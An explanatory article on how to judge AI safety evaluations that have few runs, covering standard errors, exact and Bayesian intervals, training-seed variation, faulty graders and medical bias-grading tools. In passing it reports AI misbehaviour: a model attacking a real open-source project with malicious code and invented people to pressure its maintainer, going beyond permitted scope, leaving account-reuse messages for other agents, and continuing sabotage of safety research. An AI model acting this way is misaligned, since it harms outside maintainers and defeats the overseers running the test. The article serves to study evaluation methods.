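# Bias versus imprecision in appraising AI evaluations with few runs

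## Runs, error bars and the grading of evidence

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves under conditions an evaluator sets up. Many published evaluations contain very few trials, and some contain only one. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to carry out a piece of safety research on its own, runs the test once, and finds in the log that the model corrupted the results on purpose. A reviewer collecting evidence on whether models sabotage research must then judge how strong this finding is.

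Few people would call one trial strong evidence of how often a model does something, but a reviewer can record this weakness as either risk of bias or imprecision. Risk of bias is the possibility that something in the study systematically pushed its result away from the truth. Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Medical researchers have developed procedures for judging both, but they designed them for clinical studies, so a reviewer who applies them to AI evaluations does so by analogy.

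A real case from 2026 resembles the invented one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in one run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI concluded that the behaviour was possible, but wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts. These claims concern different target quantities (the exact thing each claim is about). One run can settle whether a model is able to do something, but it gives very little information about how often the model does it.

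### What a run produces

A run is one execution of an AI system on one test item, such as an exam question, a programming problem or a whole scenario, and it yields one scored outcome. If the system is an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps and uses tools, the run also leaves a long transcript, which a person or an automated grader must read to produce the score. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a suite of 297 scenarios in which models acted as research agents inside an AI company. Language models graded the transcripts and people reviewed the grading. In the part of the test that started models partway through a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the part without such prompting, the graders flagged a few cases, which staff read and attributed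 to grader error.

A single pass is one run on each item of a test set. A single pass over 297 scenarios would contain 297 runs, so "the evaluators ran it once" can mean one outcome or several hundred. Many papers add to the confusion by using "run" for a whole pass. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) examined the reporting of only one pass, which they describe as standard practice for coding agents. They made ten passes with each of several agents over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Under identical settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent.

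Repeating an item and adding new items do different things for a study, as the work that followed the July incident illustrates. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, first studied the one transcript that contained the attack. They resumed it many times from edited summaries of the events so far, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. In one version, the summary told the model not to attack, but Mythos 5 still continued attacking in 3 of 25 runs. They then built 100 separate scenarios and tested eight models on them. Anthropic ran its own replays, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. That rate applies to one starting point,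 and no number of replays of a single transcript can show how often a model would reach such a point.

Runs on the same item differ because a model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, or fragment of a word, and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is; at zero the model takes the most likely word. The sampling seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so in principle the same seed and settings reproduce the same text. Small differences grow when a model works as an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same problem often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. They also found that scores still varied at temperature zero.

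An evaluator does not always control the seed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings. Their seed number was only a label that no part of the code read, and the models ran on other companies' servers, where the software build, load and routing could change at any time. Their results therefore reflect the variation of the whole deployed system. Identical runs of one pairing varied more than the averages of the six pairings differed from one another.

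The training seed fixes the random choices made while developers train a model, such as the order of the training examples, so a different seed gives a different model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 experiment in which Dodge and colleagues further trained an existing language model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found substantial differences between the results. Such repetition is rare for agents. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three near-replicate training runs of a model with eight billion parameters, one of which used a different learning rate. Scores on the smaller benchmarks, which had 50 to 127 tasks, varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and the paper attributes most of that variation to noise in the evaluation. Repeatedly testing one trained model reduces that noise but gives no information about the model that another training seed would have produced.

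### Standard error and the confidence interval

Statisticians express the play of chance in a result through its standard error, which estimates how far the result would typically move if someone repeated the study with fresh observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for language-model evaluations. When each run ends in a yes or a no, and a proportion *p* of *n* independent runs ends in a yes, the standard error is

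SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from *p* − 1.96 × SE to *p* + 1.96 × SE. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times and computed the interval afresh each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The error bars on a chart usually show either the standard error or this interval.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 20.9%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The standard error is √(0.209 × 0.791 / 43), about 0.062, which gives a 95% interval from about 9% to 33%. With four times as many runs and the same proportion, 36 out of 172, the interval would run from about 15% to 27%. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

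The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but these were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. When outcomes are correlated in this way, 43 runs provide less information than 43 independent runs would, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. The correction can be large. For a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error.

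The formula also relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. In the invented case at the start, with one sabotage in one run, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model always sabotages. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%, so the run is evidence against only very low rates of sabotage.

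### Why evaluators make few runs

The most obvious reason evaluations use few runs is money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists the costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with a single pass for each combination. Eight passes would have cost roughly $320,000. Long tasks are even more expensive. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one pass with OpenAI's model o1 costs about $8,000 before grading.

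Grading can cost more than the runs. Grading the full set of PaperBench results once costs about $1,320 with a small model and about $16,600 with o1 (about $830 a paper). Safety evaluations often need human readers as well. After the July incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scanning and manual analysis by experts, which took its staff hours to days.

Evaluators sometimes lose access to a model. AISI stopped all related evaluations on the morning of the discovery and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. The month before, Kumari reports, US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, and when the government lifted the controls, only a limited group of approved American organisations regained access. An outside evaluator who had completed only one run at that point could not have done a second.

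### Two instruments from medicine

A risk-of-bias tool is a structured set of questions about a single study result. The best-known examples come from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Higgins, Altman and colleagues (2011) describe the first in *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*. They rejected the older practice of adding up points for quality, because nobody could justify the weights, and asked reviewers to judge each source of bias and give written reasons. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) describe RoB 2, the tool's successor, in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*.

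A reviewer using RoB 2 picks one result from one trial, such as the estimated effect of a drug on pain, and works through five domains: how the trial randomised its patients, whether anyone departed from the intended treatment, whether outcome data are missing, how the trial measured the outcome, and whether the investigators selected the result they reported. Each domain has signalling questions, most of them factual, such as whether the people who assessed the outcome knew which treatment a patient had received. The permitted answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement for the domain of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", which the reviewer may overrule with a stated reason.

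The overall judgement follows the least favourable domain, so a result with four domains at low risk and one at high risk is at high risk overall. "Some concerns" in several domains can also add up to a high-risk judgement.

RoB 2 is a tool for randomised trials, so a similar tool for AI evaluations would need new questions. AISI found that in a number of its runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. A question about whether the prompt described the task correctly would identify this problem. A question about the number of runs would also be easy to write, but if the tool keeps the least-favourable rule, a bad enough answer to that question alone could put the whole result at high risk of bias.

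GRADE works on a different object. Its name stands for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation, and a working group of health researchers has developed it since 2000. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, set out the procedure, which the newer GRADE Book is gradually replacing. The reviewer gathers all the studies that bear on one outcome and rates how certain that body of evidence is, as high, moderate, low or very low. The type of study sets the starting level. In the usual scheme randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Then the reviewer considers five reasons for lowering the level, commonly by one step or two:

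- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree with one another;
- indirectness, a mismatch between what the researchers studied and what the claim is about;
- imprecision, which the reviewer judges against the value at which a reader would decide differently;
- publication bias, where some results never reach print.

In GRADE, three considerations, such as a very large effect, can raise the level of evidence. GRADE has no starting level for a set of model runs, so a reviewer who uses it for AI must choose one and say so.

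Higgins and colleagues note in the RoB 2 chapter that risk-of-bias assessments feed into the first GRADE domain listed above, so a weakness that a reviewer records in the risk-of-bias tool also affects the GRADE rating. Suppose the reviewer of the lone sabotage run starts the evidence at high certainty. The tool includes a question about the number of runs, and the answer "one" leads to a judgement of high risk of bias, so the reviewer lowers the certainty to moderate. The reviewer then lowers it to low for imprecision, because the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The evidence has lost two levels for the same fact, that the evaluator made a single run.

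## How bias differs from imprecision

The reviewer of the single sabotage run lowered the grade twice because both instruments had a place to record the same weakness. To record it only once, a reviewer needs definitions of bias and imprecision that apply to particular cases. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces the difference with two flawed versions of one experiment. An investigator wants to know whether pedestrians look up at the sky when they see her do it, and she decides at random when to look up and when to look straight ahead. In one version, the collaborator who records the responses misses half the people who look up. In the other, the records are perfect, but the experiment includes only four pedestrians, and one of the two who pass while she is looking up happens to be blind.

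Both faults make the effect look weaker than it is. If she repeated the experiment with the same collaborator, half the responses would go missing again. Over many repeats with four new pedestrians each time, blind people would turn up in both groups about equally often, so the chance imbalance would average out.

### The repetition test

*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017), a chapter from an earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook, defines bias and imprecision by imagining the same study repeated many times. Bias, or systematic error, is any gap between the average result and the truth. Random error is the scatter of the individual results around their average, and imprecision is the uncertainty it causes. Nobody repeats a study thousands of times, so a reviewer has to judge from the design whether a flaw would push the results in the same direction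 each time.

Reviewers speak of a *risk* of bias because they can seldom observe bias directly. The same chapter points out that a study with flawed methods may still give an unbiased result. One kind of flaw can also inflate the estimate in one study and shrink it in another. Random error is easier to see because it shows in the spread of the outcomes, and so in the confidence interval. Bias may not show in the data at all, since a thousand scores from a grader that overlooks misbehaviour look just like accurate scores for a better-behaved model.

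Cochrane's methodologists separated bias from imprecision when they designed their first risk-of-bias tool. In May 2005, 16 statisticians, epidemiologists and review authors met for three days to review a long list of candidate items. They kept those they agreed were potential biases rather than sources of imprecision or of real differences between trials. In their 2011 account of the tool, Higgins and colleagues call a study's freedom from bias "internal validity" and tell reviewers to assess it separately from precision, which depends on the number of participants and events. They write that the risk of bias can be low in a small trial with a wide confidence interval and high in a large trial with a narrow one.

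### Adding the two errors together

Statisticians combine both kinds of error in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between a study's estimate and the truth. Let *r* be the true rate, *x* the estimate from one study, and E[*x*] the average estimate over all the imagined repetitions. The error of one study splits into two parts:

*x* − *r* = (*x* − E[*x*]) + (E[*x*] − *r*)

The first bracket is the random error, which averages zero over the repetitions, and the second is the bias, which is the same every time. When one squares both sides and averages, the product of the two brackets therefore drops out, leaving

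mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance is the average squared random error, and its square root is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, and two teams measure this rate with different designs. Design A uses 10 runs and an accurate grader. Design B uses 1,000 runs, but its grader misses half the cases of misbehaviour.

| | Design A: 10 runs, sound grader | Design B: 1,000 runs, grader misses half |
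|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 20% | 10% |
| Bias | 0 | −10 points |
| Standard deviation | 12.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Mean squared error | 160 | 0.9 + 100 = 100.9 |
| Square root of that error | 12.6 points | 10.0 points |

Design B has the smaller total error, so by this measure a reader who had to rely on one of these studies would do better with it, despite its bias. But more runs help only Design A. Its mean squared error falls to 100 at 16 runs, just below Design B's, and its typical error falls to 1.3 points at 1,000 runs, while Design B would still be 10 points off after 100,000 runs.

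The two designs also give readers very different results. A typical result from Design B is 100 cases in 1,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 12%, which excludes the true rate. The most likely result from Design A is two cases in 10, with an exact 95% interval from 2.5% to 56%. That interval is too wide to be very useful, but it includes the true rate.

Design B needs information about its grader. If the team had people read a sample of the transcripts and found that the grader catches only half the cases, it could double its estimate. The corrected estimate would average 20%, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points (plus any remaining uncertainty about the grader). This would be far better than any estimate Design A could produce from 10 runs.

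A grader can cause bias without being lenient or strict. Suppose 20% of runs are bad, and a grader randomly misjudges 10% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. Of every 100 runs, it would flag 18 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 good ones on average, for a recorded rate of 26%. The mistakes don't cancel because there are four times as many good runs to misjudge. Repeating the study would still give 26% on average, so the error is bias even though each mistake is random.

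### What a repetition keeps fixed

A definition based on repeating "the same study" doesn't specify what should stay the same and what should vary between repetitions, and the training seed is the hardest case. Suppose evaluators test one released model 1,000 times with a sound grader and see misbehaviour in 25% of the runs. If their claim is about that model, the seed is a fixed property of it and causes neither bias nor imprecision.

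Suppose the researchers instead claim that the training method produces models that misbehave in 25% of runs. The model they tested is then a sample of one from all the models the method could have produced. If those models misbehave in 20% of runs on average, this one is 5 points above the average, and all 1,000 runs share that deviation. More runs of the same model would still give about 25%, so the study's data can't distinguish the deviation from a consistent fault in the grader. But the deviation is random error, because such deviations average out to zero over models trained with many different seeds.

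Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction for BERT, an early Google language model on which researchers had published thousands of papers. Most of those results came from a few released copies, so it was unclear whether a finding held for the training procedure or only for the copy. The team trained 25 new models by one procedure, changing only the training seed. In their notation *L*(*s*) is the expected performance of the model from seed *s*, and θ is the average of *L*(*s*) over all seeds. One can then write a measured result as

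measured rate = θ + [*L*(*s*) − θ] + error from the runs

For a claim about the model, the target quantity is *L*(*s*), and only the last term is error. For a claim about the method, the target is θ, and the bracket is error as well. If evaluators train *m* models and test each one *n* times, the variance of their estimate of θ is

σ²(seed) / *m* + σ²(run) / (*m* × *n*)

where σ(seed) is the standard deviation of the true rates between seeds and σ(run) that of single outcomes. To take invented figures, let the average rate be 20% and σ(seed) 5 points. A thousand runs on one model leave a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and 10,000 runs on it still leave 5.0. A thousand runs spread over ten models bring it down to 2.0.

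Someone who takes the repetition test literally might object that repeating a study means using the same seed. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the public descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular task. In their random sample of 200, 110 descriptions listed a fixed seed, and in 92 of these the seed was 42, usually because that is the software's default. An exact repetition would use 42 again and produce much the same error, and an error that recurs in every repetition is bias by definition.

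A repeated run should keep fixed whatever the claim specifies and redraw whatever it generalises over. Someone who recommends a training method isn't recommending a particular random seed, and the next user may well draw a different one. Choi and colleagues therefore define a "model recipe" as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, and treat a released model as one sample from its recipe. This presumes that nobody picked the seed for its result. A developer who tried ten seeds and reported the best would push the estimate in one direction.

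Other sciences have had the same difficulty. *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that a "random" component of uncertainty may become "systematic", or the reverse, when the measured quantity is used differently. In laboratory medicine, *Result, error and uncertainty* (2009) divides a measured value into the true value, the bias of the procedure, the laboratory's own deviation and random error. How much the last two contribute depends on the conditions under which the measurement is repeated, which the user has to specify. A laboratory that reads slightly high will do so for every sample it handles, but if a patient's samples go to many laboratories, the deviation will vary from sample to sample.

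Election polls are a rare case in which researchers soon learn the true value, so they can measure an error that many studies share. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post, describes how Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman analysed 4,221 polls from 608 state-level elections in the United States. They defined each election's bias as the gap between the average of its polls and the result. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, the average size of this gap was one percentage point. More polls of the same kind in one state would not have removed its gap, but a researcher who compares many elections can treat the gaps as another quantity that varies. *noise and bias* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that an error term may count as variance in the mathematics but "functions as 'bias'" in an experiment where it occurs only once or twice.

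### The target quantity comes first

A reviewer therefore needs to know what the claim is about before classifying a weakness. The table sorts four sources of error under three claims that someone might make from the same runs.

| Source of error | This model's rate on these test items | This model's rate on similar items | Average rate, on similar items, of models trained this way |
|---|---|---|---|
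| Chance in the model's choice of words | Random | Random | Random |
| Choice of test items | None | Random | Random |
| Training seed | None | None | Random, but shared by all runs of one model |
| Grader that misses half the cases | Systematic | Systematic | Systematic |

The entries for test items assume that the evaluators' items resemble a random sample of the wider set. If the evaluators wrote scenarios specially to provoke misbehaviour, the measured rate would differ systematically from the rate on ordinary tasks.

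The row for test items corresponds to the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions. The report analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, which published it, explains in its summary that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, even though both analyses use the same data.

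Readers can also mistake a method's average score for the score of a particular model. *ConvMemory v2* (2026) describes a system that finds relevant passages in past conversations, and reports a headline score of 0.6560 for how high it ranks the right passage. That score is an average over five training seeds. The developers did not save those five models, and the one they later released came from a separate export with seed 7. The released model's documentation states that 0.6560 is an estimate of the method's performance, not a measured score for that model. If a user treats it as the model's score anyway, averaging over more seeds would not remove the error.

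Sometimes the average is the wrong quantity to estimate. Choi and colleagues point out that a hospital or company that retrains a model on its own data needs to know how often training produces a model too poor to use. More training runs make the average more precise, but the average still does not measure that failure rate.

The faulty grader in Design B distorts some claims more than others. Suppose two models have true misbehavior rates of 20% and 10%, and the grader misses half of each model's misbehavior. It will record rates of 10% and 5%. The difference between the models shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the claim that one misbehaves twice as often as the other is still correct.

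In their handbook chapter on RoB 2, Higgins and colleagues ask medical reviewers to choose the target quantity before using the tool: the effect of *assigning* patients to a treatment or the effect of *adhering* to it. If some patients simply choose to stop taking a drug, this does not bias an estimate of the effect of assignment, because patients in ordinary care stop too. But dropping those patients from the analysis to estimate the effect of adherence may seriously bias the result, since patients who stop may differ in health from those who continue.

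### Groups that differ by chance

Clinical trial researchers have long argued about a problem that resembles having a single training seed. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, which may put sicker patients in one group. Greenland (1990), in *Randomization, Statistics, and Causal Inference*, illustrates this with two patients who arrive at a hospital after heart attacks. A coin toss decides which of them receives the drug lidocaine. With or without the drug, one will die within 72 hours and the other will survive, so the drug's true effect is zero.

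If the coin assigns lidocaine to the dying patient, everyone on the drug dies and everyone off it lives, so the estimated difference in risk is +1. If the coin falls the other way, the estimate is −1. The average of the two possible results is zero, which is the right answer, so the trial passes the repetition test, but each result is as far from zero as possible. Epidemiologists call such a comparison confounded, meaning that it mixes the effect of the treatment with pre-existing differences between the patients. Greenland argues that confounding is a property of one particular allocation, whereas statistical bias is an average over all the allocations that could have occurred.

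Cochrane's guidance on these imbalances has changed. In the 2017 chapter, Higgins and colleagues warned that an imbalance in factors strongly related to the outcome can bias the estimate, and that this can happen "through chance alone". They told reviewers to note any unexplained imbalance large enough to exaggerate the effect. In the current chapter, Higgins and colleagues say that chance imbalances are not a source of systematic bias and that RoB 2 is not meant to identify them. Reviewers examine the patients' characteristics at the start only for signs that randomisation went wrong. The 2017 chapter includes an example from a trial of the blood-pressure drug captopril, in which the groups differed slightly in height, weight and blood pressure, but with *p*-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸. Chance hardly ever produces such differences, so randomisation by sealed envelopes had probably failed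 at some centres.

If reviewers applied the current rule to AI, they would treat a seed that nobody selected for its result like Greenland's coin toss. A single seed would then count towards imprecision when the claim is about the training method.

The comparison is limited because a trial with 1,000 patients usually makes many separate allocations, while a study of one trained model contains a single draw of the seed. The trial's own data therefore show roughly how much chance could have shifted the result. Greenland and Robins (2009) explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that the confidence limits of a randomised trial capture the uncertainty about any confounding that remains after randomisation. But as Sellam and colleagues note, nobody can estimate the variation between seeds from a single model. A study of one model is closer to a trial in which one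 coin toss decides which of two hospitals will use a new drug. No matter how many patients each hospital treats, their outcomes cannot separate the effect of the drug from the difference between the hospitals.

### The unlucky single result

Readers usually have one result and no repetitions to average, so it may seem irrelevant that the errors would cancel in the long run. Greenland concedes that long-run cancellation should provide "little comfort" to someone interpreting a single result, because what matters is the confounding in that result. Senn (2012), in *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, quotes the philosopher John Worrall, who argues that if indefinitely many factors could be out of balance, the probability that at least one of them is may well be high. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, concludes from a series of simple mathematical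 models that considerable imbalance is the rule in small and medium-sized samples.

The objection holds for Design A. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 20%, there is about an 11% chance that the model will not misbehave in any of ten runs. A reader who then concluded that it never misbehaves would be wrong by 20 percentage points, twice the error of someone who trusted the faulty grader.

The two errors can be equally large, but a reader can judge only the imprecision from the reported interval. When 10 runs produce no cases, the exact 95% interval is 0 to 31%, so the reader can see that a rate of 20% is still possible. Design B's interval of 8% to 12% doesn't show that half the cases are missing. The remedies also differ, because more data reduces random error but not bias. Greenland observes that experimenters who randomise can make severe confounding as improbable as they like by enlarging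 the groups. Similarly, at a true rate of 20%, 100 runs would almost never produce zero cases. Random errors also tend to cancel when reviewers pool independent studies.

Greenland and Robins add that, for this kind of uncertainty, the number of participants matters only through the confidence limits. By analogy, a reviewer who has considered a properly calculated interval has already allowed for the small number of runs and has no reason to mark the study down for it again. But the interval must include every random error that bears on the claim. If evaluators base a claim about a training method on one model and calculate the interval only from that model's runs, the interval does not reflect variation between training seeds, just as it does not reflect bias from a faulty grader. The reviewer must then either widen the interval, using evidence from other studies about how much seeds matter,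 or accept the finding only as a claim about that model.

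## Few runs and single seeds

Papers that report results from "a single run" may be describing very different designs. One team asks a model 500 questions once each. Another takes a model through one long scenario once. A third fine-tunes one model with each of two training methods, then tests both models on thousands of prompts. Chance affects all of these results, but the usual confidence interval accounts for all the relevant chance variation only in the 500-question design, and only if the questions are independent of one another.

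### One pass over many items

Miller treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar items. The score on an item then has two parts: the average the model would reach over endless attempts at it, and the deviation of this particular attempt from that average. If evaluators run each of *n* items *k* times and average all the scores, the variance of the mean is

variance = ( V(between items) + V(within items) / *k* ) / *n*

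V(between items) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. V(within items) is the variance of repeated runs on one item, averaged over the items. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding runs per item reduces only the within-item term.

Miller considers a yes-or-no test on which the model's chance of success on each item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance within items is 1/6. Running every item twice cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, while using the same number of runs on twice as many items cuts it by half. Repeating each item without limit would cut it by only two-thirds.

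The formula also implies that one pass is enough for a valid interval. Let *p* be the average success rate over the larger set of items. An item with success rate *x* has a within-item variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which averages *p* − E[*x*²] over all items. The variance between items is E[*x*²] − *p*². The two add up to *p*(1 − *p*) however the difficulties are distributed, and the usual standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is based on this total. An interval from a single pass therefore already allows for the chance in the model's answers. Evaluators can't tell from one pass how much of the variance comes from the items and how much from the runs, but they don't need that split to estimate the total.

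Repeated passes separate the variance due to chance in the runs from the variance due to the choice of problems. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of 500 problems over ten passes, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between passes. The formula gives a single pass a standard error of 2.1 points, so chance in the runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance and the choice of problems for the rest. The single-pass interval is therefore about twice as wide as needed for a claim about these 500 problems, but about right for a claim about similar problems.

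Detecting a small difference between two agents takes more than one pass per agent, even when both attempt the same problems. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. They calculate that, with this much variation, evaluators need about nine passes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of two points, and 36 for an improvement of one point.

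Scores vary more on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 sampling seeds for each of nine models, with the worst instability on mathematics tests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, since chance in independent runs can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points on 30 questions.

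All of this assumes that the items are independent. Evaluators can violate this assumption by, for example, counting repeated answers as new items. In Miller's example, 100 items with ten runs each give a standard error of 3.2 points, but treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives 1.6.

The items may also share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test with many variants generated from each problem template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points between draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points. The ordinary confidence interval was almost equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

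Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from one source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten variants per template, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 problems carry roughly as much information as 13 independent ones. The problem is much milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The project accounts for only about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's outcomes.

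Once reviewers have checked how many separate sources the items come from, they can therefore accept the error in a single pass as random and the published interval as an adequate measure of that error.

### Intervals for small samples

The interval *p* ± 1.96 × SE fails for very small samples, as it did for the lone sabotage run. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model succeeds on very few questions, the interval can extend below zero.

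Three replacements avoid these failures. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, excludes rates that would make the observed result too improbable. If a model misbehaves in none of ten runs, the interval ends at a true rate of *r* = 31%, where the probability of that result, (1 − *r*)¹⁰, falls to 2.5%. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, *s* cases in *n* runs give a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

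| Cases of misbehaviour | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, all rates equally plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 run | 100% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 16% to 99% |
| 0 in 10 runs | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 in 20 runs | −5% to 15% | 0% to 25% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| 80 in 1,000 runs | 6% to 10% | 6% to 10% | 6% to 10% | 6% to 10% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one, which is usually wider than it needs to be. They concede that the usual formula works when its assumptions hold, but add that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples. They deliberately don't give a sample size above which the usual formula is safe.

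The methods differ most for a single run, where the data are least informative. The Bayesian lower limit of 16% comes largely from the prior, which treats a sabotage rate of 90% as being as plausible as one of 1%. Few reviewers believe that about sabotage, and a prior that favoured low rates would give a much lower limit. The exact interval is safer for a lone incident.

### One scenario, run once

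When evaluators run one scenario once, both *n* and *k* equal 1. The usual estimate of variance divides by *n* − 1, which is zero, so the result contains no information about spread. The exact interval still gives limits for a yes-or-no outcome, because the variance depends only on the rate. For a graded score, such as 0.8 out of 1, evaluators need evidence from other runs to calculate an interval.

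A model's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that several models attempted three times each. Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reach it reliably. Doubao scored 0.10 every time. One run from each model would not have shown which scores would recur.

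A test can have a stable average even if many of its scenarios are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. The overall quality index varied little (mean 67.28 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94). Of the 32 scenarios, 15 passed the formal check every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A paper that reported the index from a single run would therefore be fairly reliable, but one that described a single scenario from that run would have an even chance of choosing an unstable one.

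When a single run of one scenario is used to estimate that scenario's own rate, the error is random, and the exact interval captures it. The interval would apply to the average rate across similar scenarios only if the evaluators had chosen the scenario at random, but they usually choose one because they expect something interesting to happen in it.

### How often a model changes its answer

Two studies of safety prompts measured how well a single response represents a model's behaviour on a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a "flip" when responses to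 the same request received different labels.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a single response would misclassify a request, meaning that its label differs from the majority label among all responses to that request at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Requests with a flip among five responses, average of four models | Requests misclassified by one response, Llama 3.1 8B |
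|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 9.7% |

Larsen compared responses with the majority label from all 20 responses to each request. A single response misclassified 7.5% of requests, and using ten responses reduced this to 2.2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the majority label includes the responses being tested.

Some of the flips come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text five times for each of 154 requests, but the grader still labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. The grader alone therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The three-way labels also add flips. With all three labels, 24.9% of requests had at least one flip over 20 responses. That share fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen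 merged it with refusal instead.

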